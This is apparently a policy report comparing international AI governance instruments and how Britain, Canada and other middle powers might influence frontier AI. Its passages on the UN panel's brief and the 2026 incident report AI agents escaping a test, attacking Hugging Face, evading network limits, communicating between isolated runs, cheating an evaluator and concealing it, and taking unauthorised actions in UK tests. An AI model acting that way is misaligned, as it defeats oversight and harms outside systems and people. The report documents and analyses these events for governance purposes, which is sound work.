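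UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Its members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists two tools that accompany the Recommendation, a method for assessing whether a country is ready for AI and an ethical impact assessment. Governments decide for themselves whether to act on the results.

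The table compares these texts with the summit texts and with the newer arrangements described below. "None" under legal force means the instrument creates no legal duty.

| Instrument | Members | Legal force | Subject | Means of checking compliance | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations (2023–2026) | From 28 countries and the EU (Bletchley) to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency (New Delhi) | None | Frontier risks at first, later mainly access and growth | None | Endorsed all except Paris | Endorsed all |
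| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | None | Severe risks from frontier AI | Companies publish safety frameworks | Announced them with South Korea | Welcomed them; Cohere signed |
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | 47 adherents, including the EU (2024) | None | Trustworthy AI in general | The OECD surveys national policies | Yes | Yes |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | 193 member states at adoption | None | Ethics of AI | Governments report every four years | Yes | Yes |
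| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | G7 and the EU; companies apply it | None | Developers of advanced AI | Companies answer a public questionnaire | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 20 countries and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified (October 2026) | Binding once in force | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports to the other parties; national oversight bodies | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified |
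| EU AI Act (2024) | 27 EU countries | Binding | AI systems and general-purpose models in the EU | Regulators can investigate and fine | No, but exporters must comply | No, but exporters must comply |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | 40 experts; all 193 UN members | None | Evidence on AI; cooperation on governing it | None | Yes, as a UN member | Yes, as a UN member |
| US–China dialogue (2026) | United States and China | None announced | Risks and benefits of advanced AI | None announced | No | No |
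| White House accord (2026) | US president and six companies | None | Companies' internal controls | External auditors | No | No |

The two binding instruments impose no duties on the American or Chinese government, and the texts that both governments have endorsed, such as the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, are not binding.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 began its Hiroshima process in May 2023, when Japan held the chair, and published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. Under the code's 11 actions, developers should look for risks before and after releasing a model, using independent testers as well as their own, and publish what the model can and cannot do. They should also guard against theft, share information about incidents and help people recognise AI-generated material. The G7 governments listed weapons, cyberattacks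 and models that copy themselves among the risks, half a year before ministers in Seoul named similar ones.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code has no risk thresholds and no promise to stop. For more than a year it also had no procedure for finding out who followed it. The OECD introduced one on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Companies fill in a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had reported by September 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and several Japanese companies.

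Companies that complete the OECD questionnaire all answer the same questions, so an official in Ottawa can compare what two of them say about outside testing. Safety frameworks are harder to compare because each company organises its own differently. But the OECD does not verify the questionnaire answers, and a company that admits to weak practices breaks no rule. If the Seoul signatories also had to state their thresholds in the questionnaire and say which models had crossed them, each summit would have the progress report that the series lacks.

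### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member states. It says it began work on an AI treaty in 2019 and that Canada, Japan and the United States took part in the negotiations. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

Under the Council of Europe's convention (2024), each party must ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a city used AI to decide who receives housing benefit, for example, the government would need rules requiring the city to assess the risks, monitor the system and document how it works. Rejected applicants would have to receive enough information to contest the decision, and be able to complain to an authority. Each party must also consider banning uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, and must set up an independent body to oversee compliance.

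International supervision is weaker. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards. The conference may recommend how to interpret the convention, but it cannot fine a government, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Any party may leave with about three months' notice.

The convention has three large gaps. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence, or research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing those systems could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption matters for frontier AI. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, the test affected outsiders, so a government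 could argue that the convention would have applied. That argument would be harder to make about a dangerous experiment that stayed inside the company.

The convention's rules on private companies are a compromise between governments that wanted it to cover companies fully and others, led by the United States, that wanted it to cover only public bodies. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Britain and Canada have not yet made a declaration, though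 they may wait until they ratify.

By 23 October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the convention. Britain signed on the first day and Canada in February 2025. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament voted 455 to 101 in favour, according to sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Even if enough governments had ratified it on 4 December 2026, it would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

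The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. The three ratifications required from Council members must therefore come from the 15 other signatories, of which Britain is the largest. The convention would come into force if Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Canada ratified it.

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). A government gains a reputation for supporting the first binding AI treaty without having to change its laws at once. Parliamentary approval also takes time, and some governments may be wary of a conference that could gradually build common expectations. Signing still obliges a government, under the law of treaties, not to defeat the treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify it.

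### The EU AI Act outside Europe

The AI Act is a regional law, but it applies to Canadian exporters as well as British ones. A Toronto developer that sells a hiring tool in Germany must meet the Act's requirements, although Canadians do not elect the EU's lawmakers.

Technical standards extend this influence. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 the EU recognised the Act's first harmonised standard, which describes how a provider of high-risk AI should manage quality and monitor its product after sale. Companies do not have to use the standard, but regulators will presume that any company that follows it meets the corresponding requirements. Britain has more say over these standards than over the law, because its national standards body stayed in the European standards organisations after Brexit.

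The Act also gives legal backing to some of the Seoul promises, and Velasco and colleagues say the summits provided a base for the EU's code of practice. But the EU cannot act against a developer that sells nothing in its market, and a company may delay releasing a model there to avoid the trouble of complying.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Both cover only non-military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate.

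The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, covering subjects from health care and education to security and human rights. Ressa said that members included a finding only if it had broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Existing safety tools often depend on limited test data disclosed by companies, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

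The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on a single subject, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Its main evidence was the Hugging Face attack. According to the brief, OpenAI's agents got round network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all without a human directing the individual steps.

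Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said all three had come together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, better security would help with this generation of agents but might fail against a later generation that understands the security measures.

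The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but made no recommendations. This caution makes the brief harder to dismiss as campaigning, though some governments may find it unhelpful. A bigger limitation is that the panel has no right to demand a company's records and relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, METR's investigation and other published research.

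The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, a few days after the preliminary report, which the UN had sent to all its members. Any of the 193 members can speak in the dialogue, so a country without an AI company does not need a host's invitation. The co-chairs write a summary, and governments do not negotiate a joint text. This spares governments weeks of argument over wording, but leaves no commitments that others can later hold them to. The dialogue will move to New York in 2027, when the panel's first full assessment is due, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

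### Arrangements made by the largest powers

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using its now-preferred term for artificial intelligence, and said the dialogue would meet by November.

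Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said both sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. If, for example, an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation.

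The results so far are limited. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent said after the meeting that the presidents had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement includes this. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but mentions no specific military commitment. The two governments want to avoid an accident, but they are also competing to lead in AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips.

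On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate White House accord on internal controls, with an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, under which they had to explain how outsiders help to check their work. The accord is more specific about who does the checking. Foreign governments have no part in it and will benefit only if the auditors publish or share their findings.

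China has put forward a larger plan. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list its Global AI Governance Initiative, two versions of a safety framework that addresses loss of control, and a Global AI Governance Action Plan. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote for the China-based World Internet Conference, want a global system centred on the UN. They criticise export controls for treating AI as a zero-sum contest.

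These proposals appeal to countries that resent depending on American technology and were not invited into the smaller Western groups. They would also suit China, which usually finds more support in the General Assembly than the United States does and could host the new organisation. Chinese companies have been among the least open, and none of those that signed the Seoul commitments has published a safety framework. Still, China's interest in preventing loss of control may well be sincere, because an AI system that nobody can stop would threaten the Communist Party's authority too.

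### Who has to report an incident?

Nearly all of these arrangements include incident reporting. Airlines report near misses so that others can correct a fault before it kills anyone. The UN panel sees a similar need in AI because no single company or country encounters enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

So far, different groups of governments have repeated the same good intention to keep track of AI incidents and risks. In the 2023 Hiroshima code, the G7 asked developers to share information about incidents, but did not specify which incidents, by when or with whom. In Seoul, leaders said their safety institutes might monitor incidents. Parties to the Council of Europe convention will have to exchange information about serious risks "as appropriate", including risks that arise in research, although the convention otherwise excludes most research.

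The OECD has defined what counts as an AI incident and in 2025 proposed a common reporting form, so that a report from Japan can be compared with one from Canada. It also runs a public incident monitor. The number of incidents it lists rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. But the monitor draws on news reports, so some of the increase reflects greater attention to AI, and incidents that companies keep secret are missing.

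The EU turned the idea into a duty through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The code of practice gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California also requires reports, but mainly when someone has been hurt, a catastrophic risk has materialised or a model has deceived its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

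The US government has relied on requests. On 9 October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force called on companies to disclose incidents immediately. A week later three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being told to, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin records.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and copies patient records from hospitals in Munich and Toronto. If the model falls under the AI Act, the company must tell the EU's AI Office. It may not have to tell California, since nobody has been hurt. The White House would like to be told and might alert Beijing if Chinese systems were at risk. But none of these arrangements obliges the company, the EU or the United States to tell the Canadian government that the agent was responsible. The hospital in Toronto would see an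 intrusion and might blame it on an ordinary criminal.

The instruments reinforce one another where one supplies what another lacks. For example, a regulator can use the OECD's definitions. But governments have repeated the general promise more often than they have arranged to share reports across borders. They could fix much of this without a new treaty by agreeing to use the same reporting form and to pass on any report that concerns another country.

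### The argument over overlapping forums

Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that a loose set of institutions can be more flexible than a single comprehensive one, and can adapt better to different subjects. AI offers some support for this. The Council of Europe adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word, and the EU followed it closely, so all three now use the term to mean roughly the same thing. A small group could also act when a larger one could not agree. If governments had waited for all 193 UN members to agree, they would have had no joint tests or company frameworks by 2025.

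Having several forums, rather than one world body for AI, also lets a government that dislikes one of them cooperate through the others. The United States voted against the UN panel's appointments, but it still attends meetings of the institutes' network and talks to China about incidents.

*The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), by Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, makes the case against fragmented international law, arguing that it favours powerful states, which can choose the forum that suits them and create a new one when an old one becomes inconvenient. That describes recent American policy fairly well. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He has preferred a dialogue with one rival and an accord with six companies, neither of which gives other governments a say.

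Middle powers also choose the commitments that suit them. Britain complained that the Paris summit statement was too vague about global governance. Yet five months earlier it had signed the Council of Europe convention, which provides for national oversight, regular reports and a conference to review them. Britain could have helped bring the convention into force by ratifying it. Instead, ministers have been able to cite their signature, their institute and their summit record when asked what Britain is doing.

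Poorer countries face a different problem. A foreign ministry with two or three people working on technology cannot prepare properly for a summit, a UN dialogue, a UNESCO review and a standards meeting in the same year. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh are right that a system centred on the UN would be easier for such countries to follow. But the United States would probably stay away or weaken it, and most frontier developers are American.

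The weak agreements seem to do harm mainly by giving governments an excuse not to complete the strong ones. Closing the UN dialogue would not make Britain or Canada ratify the convention any sooner. It would help more if each forum asked its members what they had done about the promises they made in the others.

### What the summits offer

The summits' clearest advantage is who attends. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. The UN includes every government, but companies are not members, and leaders rarely go there to negotiate safety tests with them. A summit can bring together American and Chinese officials, heads of other governments and the executives who control frontier models.

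The summits also set deadlines. Velasco and colleagues think the regular meetings turned general discussions into firm promises, because companies agreed in Seoul to present their frameworks by the Paris summit. They add that attention from heads of government strengthened the safety teams inside companies. An employee who wants money for testing has a better argument when the chief executive will soon have to answer questions from a prime minister. A convention that takes years to enter into force does not put this pressure on companies that are about to release a model.

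The early summits also concentrated on the most capable models. Velasco and colleagues compare this with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which succeeded partly because it dealt only with substances that damage the ozone layer. The later summits gave up much of the advantage of a narrow focus. Velasco and colleagues also recommend that the summits, the UN and the institutes' network stay in regular contact, coordinate their schedules and share information. A summit could then question the companies about the UN panel's evidence, which the panel has no power to do.

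The United States and China now have their own dialogue and no longer need a summit to discuss AI incidents, so it is slightly less significant that the summits bring them together. But attending the summits has become more valuable for countries outside that dialogue, including Britain and Canada.

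## How can middle powers influence AI they do not build?

A middle power cannot order an American or Chinese company to stop training a model, but it may have something the company or its government wants, such as paying customers, specialised machines, electricity or a place to negotiate. It gains influence if it can withhold this, or offer more of it, without losing too much itself.

### Meetings and tests

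Calling a summit is the cheapest way to gain influence. Any government can try it, and the host can shape the agenda and the text, but guests can refuse to sign and the next host can choose a different topic. Three days before leaders met in New Delhi in February 2026, Anton Leicht argued in his policy newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that the best international AI policy is to fix national strategies. Most of the work probably is national, but governments can do both, since a summit costs little compared with a national AI programme.

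A middle power with a trusted testing team can establish facts about AI models that would otherwise come from the companies that build them. Britain has the best-funded public team, and Canada, Japan and Singapore also have institutes. In July 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people 19 times across ten test runs, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A minister can use that figure to decide whether hospitals may use such agents, but the developer doesn't have to act on it. Developers can also turn to private groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models under voluntary agreements. Testers complain that their access to models is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks.

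### Rules for access to a market

A government has more power over a company that wants to sell to its people, because it can set conditions on those sales. The EU, with about 450 million inhabitants, has the most such power outside the United States and China. Its data protection law led many foreign companies to change how they handled data everywhere, since a separate system for Europe would have cost more.

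AI may not work the same way. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a developer can sell one model worldwide and give only European customers the extra risk assessments and documents, which are cheap compared with training. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a developer that has trained a model to refuse help with biological weapons has little reason to train a second version without that safeguard.

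The EU can also fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies this limit to three imaginary developers, each earning a fifth of its revenue in the EU.

| Annual worldwide revenue | 3% of revenue | Maximum fine | Revenue lost each year by leaving the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | €20 million |
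| €1 billion | €30 million | €30 million | €200 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | €4 billion |

If the largest developer left the European market, it would lose almost seven times the maximum fine in revenue each year. But if serving its European customers costs it €3.4 billion a year, it would give up only €600 million in annual profit, the same as the maximum fine. If it loses money on those customers, leaving would save it money at first, although its rivals would gain the customers.

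Most developers would rather comply or pay the fine. If complying means employing 100 more people at €300,000 each, it costs €30 million a year, a twentieth of the fine, and the developer will probably comply. If it means holding back a new model for three months and losing €1 billion in sales worldwide, the developer might prefer to pay. So the fine gives companies a good reason to test and document their models, but a weaker one to delay them. To get a delay, the European Commission would have to use its power to restrict or withdraw a model, or at least threaten to.

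In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht (2026) doubts that the EU would enforce its rules once they became a real burden, because developers could ask the US government for help. Trade figures support his view. The EU exports more than €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so an extra tariff of one percentage point would come to over €5 billion, more than eight times the largest fine in the table. He accepts that the code's safety chapter is an effective way to apply the law, but questions whether it adds enough to California's law to justify the effort.

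Britain and Canada together have about a quarter as many people as the EU, so a developer could more easily ignore rules that the two countries wrote themselves. They would gain more by copying the EU's rules, because a company that refused to comply would lose all three markets, while one that complied would have little extra to do. So far, even the places with binding rules have not coordinated them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. South Korea sets its threshold ten times higher and adds two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations therefore falls under the EU's strictest duties but outside South Korea's.

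### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 19 national jurisdictions and the EU, none of which has a frontier developer by their definition. Their inclusion of Britain is debatable because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for passages on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each passage, they recorded who has to act, how strongly the duty is worded, and whether the document is legally binding. For example, Canada's promise to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute counts as a passage on testing, but it is a government commitment in a strategy and requires nothing of developers. The researchers also recorded when a complete search found nothing.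 An AI model proposed many of the classifications, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

The 101 documents covered in the paper contain 382 relevant provisions, but only 22% are binding, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Of the twenty, only the EU and South Korea legally require developers to evaluate their models, although the paper's abstract names only the EU.

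Britain has 44 provisions, one fewer than Australia, which has the most outside the EU. Twelve are binding, but all twelve are in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Britain's only working provision on incident reporting calls for companies to have a reporting procedure but doesn't call for them to report anything. Britain does better on testing. UK AISI's approach and the EU's code are the only documents in the sample that provide for "human uplift" tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

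Canada covers three of the four subjects but does not require the reporting of serious incidents. A Canadian expert told the researchers that the country's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert did not expect a general AI law, since the government's priority is to commercialise the technology.

These counts cover only what governments have written down, so they don't measure what companies do. The researchers also left out defence and national security, where Britain may have unpublished rules. Some guidance has more force than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. British and Canadian financial regulators could apply similar pressure by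 expecting banks to buy only models that independent testers have examined. This would influence developers without a new law, but only those that want banks as customers.

Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can fill such gaps on their own, before agreeing internationally on which capabilities to ban. Britain, for instance, could let a regulator restrict a model after a bad result in a UK AISI evaluation.

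### Chips, purchasing and computing power

Some middle powers make things that advanced AI depends on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and those machines use German optics. Taiwan manufactures most of the best chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with them. Governments can require export licences for such products and refuse to grant them. The Netherlands and Japan used export licensing in 2023 to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

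Both acted under American pressure, however, and against America's rival. If the Dutch government imposed similar restrictions on the United States, ASML would lose sales while existing data centres kept running, and Washington could retaliate. Brookings points out that American export rules already cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, and advises against using these positions to apply pressure. Leicht thinks doing so would be "economically suicidal", though he fears desperate governments might try. Britain and Canada have less to withhold. Much of the industry uses processor designs from the British company Arm, but a Japanese group controls the company. Canada mainly supplies minerals.

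Governments are also large customers. Japan's 2026 purchasing guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to show that someone has checked the system before release and again after a major update. If Britain, Canada and Japan used the same checklist, a developer could satisfy all three governments at once but would lose their business if it refused. But a ministry that badly needs a particular model may waive the checks.

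In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposes that countries exchange computing power for access to AI models. A country would help AI companies build data centres quickly, ideally a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. In return, it would get a contract giving its businesses new models at the same time as American businesses. The AI companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington if it tried to cut that country off. Leicht prefers such contracts to deals with the US government because the government can reopen its deals over unrelated issues. In December 2025, he says, American negotiators brought food standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain.

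A contract of this kind would secure supply but would not improve safety. It also would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models for everyone. Leicht acknowledges that the suspension was consistent with equal access, since Americans could not use the models either.

### Mediation between the United States and China

A mediator can host rivals, carry proposals between them or supply technical facts that neither would accept from the other. In 1976 Sweden persuaded governments at the disarmament talks in Geneva to set up a group of seismologists, who worked out how to detect underground nuclear tests. American and Soviet experts took part, and their work became the basis of the monitoring network for the 1996 test ban treaty. The treaty has never entered into force, but the network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

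A similar group could work out how inspectors might tell whether a data centre is training a model that governments have agreed to ban. Switzerland or Singapore could host it more easily than Britain or Canada, whose intelligence services work closely with America's. Washington and Beijing now talk directly about AI, so they need a go-between mainly for technical work that neither trusts the other to do.

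### The rival strategies

Middle powers have limited money and goodwill, and their advisers disagree about how to use them. BetaKit reported that speakers at the June 2026 meeting in Ottawa wanted middle powers, possibly led by Canada, to form a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. In the same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States. A coalition without the United States could agree on stricter rules but would have no jurisdiction over most frontier developers. US leadership would provide that jurisdiction, but the Trump administration could block any rule it disliked.

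Three guest writers for RUSI, Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern, want Britain and Canada to concentrate on deploying AI. They propose a partnership with a joint fund for defence AI, shared purchasing and standards, joint testing of models, military exercises with AI systems, and a visa and exchange programme for specialists. Allies in Europe and Asia could join later. The two governments could start on most of this soon. But a country that uses foreign models in more hospitals and factories also has more to lose if the supplier withdraws them. As a customer, it also has far more influence over how a company tests its products than over what the company trains next.

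Brookings is more concerned with keeping alternatives. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share what is too expensive for one country, such as large training runs and computing centres, while each controls its own use of them. They would also commit to buying from one another, to give new suppliers a dependable income. They would start with AI for power grids, ports, hospitals and sensitive manufacturing, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

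Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years and acknowledges that existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, also shows how hard it is to become independent. It has 44 investors but plans to use about 27,500 American Nvidia chips. Washington may also object. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning governments that they could not combine membership in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

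Leicht estimates that a joint frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies may invest in 2026. He thinks a group of rich democracies could afford it, but doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share without knowing who would buy the model.

Other plans would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the American research non-profit MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while leaving today's safe applications in use. MIRI argues that such a ban could work without every country joining if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and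 cloud computing.

The AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI propose an agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders and punish dangerous research with sanctions, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat such research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan together have about a quarter of the output but only about 8% of the people, so they would need a country as populous as India to join.

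Leicht praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what it would take to restrain the superpowers, but thinks it would be impossible to win support for their plan, partly because any member could gain a great deal by defecting. Members would also take a terrible risk by threatening force against a nuclear-armed state to prevent a disaster that its leaders did not believe in.

Forethought, a research organisation, plans for the possibility that someone does build superintelligence. It wants middle powers to secure access to frontier models and keep assets that give them bargaining power, including factories and, for those that have them, nuclear weapons. They would use this leverage to obtain a superintelligence that refuses to crush them. But they would have to trust a safeguard inside somebody else's model, and nobody can yet check such a safeguard with much confidence.

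More broadly, Leicht objects that safety advocates ask middle powers to use their scarce influence for the world's benefit rather than their own. He says many advocates were reluctant to support European computing centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race. He thinks this damages the advocates' credibility at home and lets American opponents dismiss safety as a European import. He would rather they helped governments defend against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, and prepare for a time when American companies take over work and middle powers can no longer tax the income from it.

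His case for defence is persuasive, because a country that cannot stop others from building a dangerous model has more need of secure networks and vaccines. But he separates national from global interests too sharply, since a pandemic that began with a Californian model would reach Canada too. Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these countries have already made the change he recommends, because their rules mostly concern the use of AI. If so, efforts to regulate developers have not kept governments from regulating use.

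### Would a Canadian call for a pause change nothing?

An adviser in Ottawa said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause. The adviser wanted a coalition first, because Canada did not yet have "the right chips", apparently meaning bargaining chips.

The prediction is probably right about the first few weeks. Canada could pass a law to stop Cohere, but Schwab and colleagues place the company's models below the frontier, based on the computing power used to train them. No American or Chinese developer would have to slow down. Canada also sells most of its exports to the United States, and Trump had already threatened it with tariffs that year.

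Over a longer period, however, Canada could have some influence. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint pause that others can verify. If Canada proposed how inspectors would verify a pause, both companies would have to say whether they meant their endorsement. Employees who want middle powers to do more would also have a specific plan to support. A speech alone would soon be forgotten, but one backed by a draft text, a deadline and other governments might not be. Canada took this approach to the treaty banning landmines.

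### What earlier coalitions achieved

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within 14 months to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. The established disarmament talks worked by consensus and had produced only limited restrictions. Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and others worked with campaigners to negotiate a treaty outside those talks. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty's members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States has never joined, but it has paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

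The landmine ban shows that Canada can start a treaty without the great powers, but AI differs in important ways. Many of the countries that signed the ban had mines of their own to destroy, whereas a country without a frontier developer has no frontier models to shut down. A mine stored in Russia does not endanger Canada, but a single dangerous AI model might. Rich armies could give up these mines fairly easily, while companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. Even the mine ban weakened when members felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

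The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer parallel. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt it, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined or given up a warhead because of it. Its supporters hope it will make having the weapons shameful over time. Stigma might work faster on AI companies, which depend on customers and staff in many countries, but a pause in AI development might be needed within a few years.

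Middle powers can also expect retaliation. Canada chaired the group of governments that pushed for the International Criminal Court, which 120 countries voted to create in 1998 despite American opposition. The court exists, but the US Congress responded with a law that lets the president use all necessary means to free Americans detained by the court. The United States has since imposed sanctions on the court's judges and prosecutors.

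The Montreal Protocol worked better because its members restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a reason to join. The United States also supported it, and DuPont, the largest American producer, expected to sell substitutes. For an AI pause, Canada would need support from the EU, which could restrict access to its market, and from the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean chip suppliers, which could withhold supplies. This support would matter more than a long list of signatories. Canada would also have to persuade companies that they could still make money during the pause.

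## What are Britain and Canada trying to agree now?

Several events in 2026 made an agreement on AI safety more urgent. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. On 4 September a committee of MPs asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that attack, in a letter on the UK Parliament website. Later that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower frontier AI development, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026).

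Canada has since signed two new international texts on AI safety, and Britain was not listed as a signatory to either at publication. Britain is putting its effort into the Manchester Compact, which it wants G20 leaders to agree in November 2027. The two countries have also renewed a bilateral partnership.

### From Évian to the Security Council

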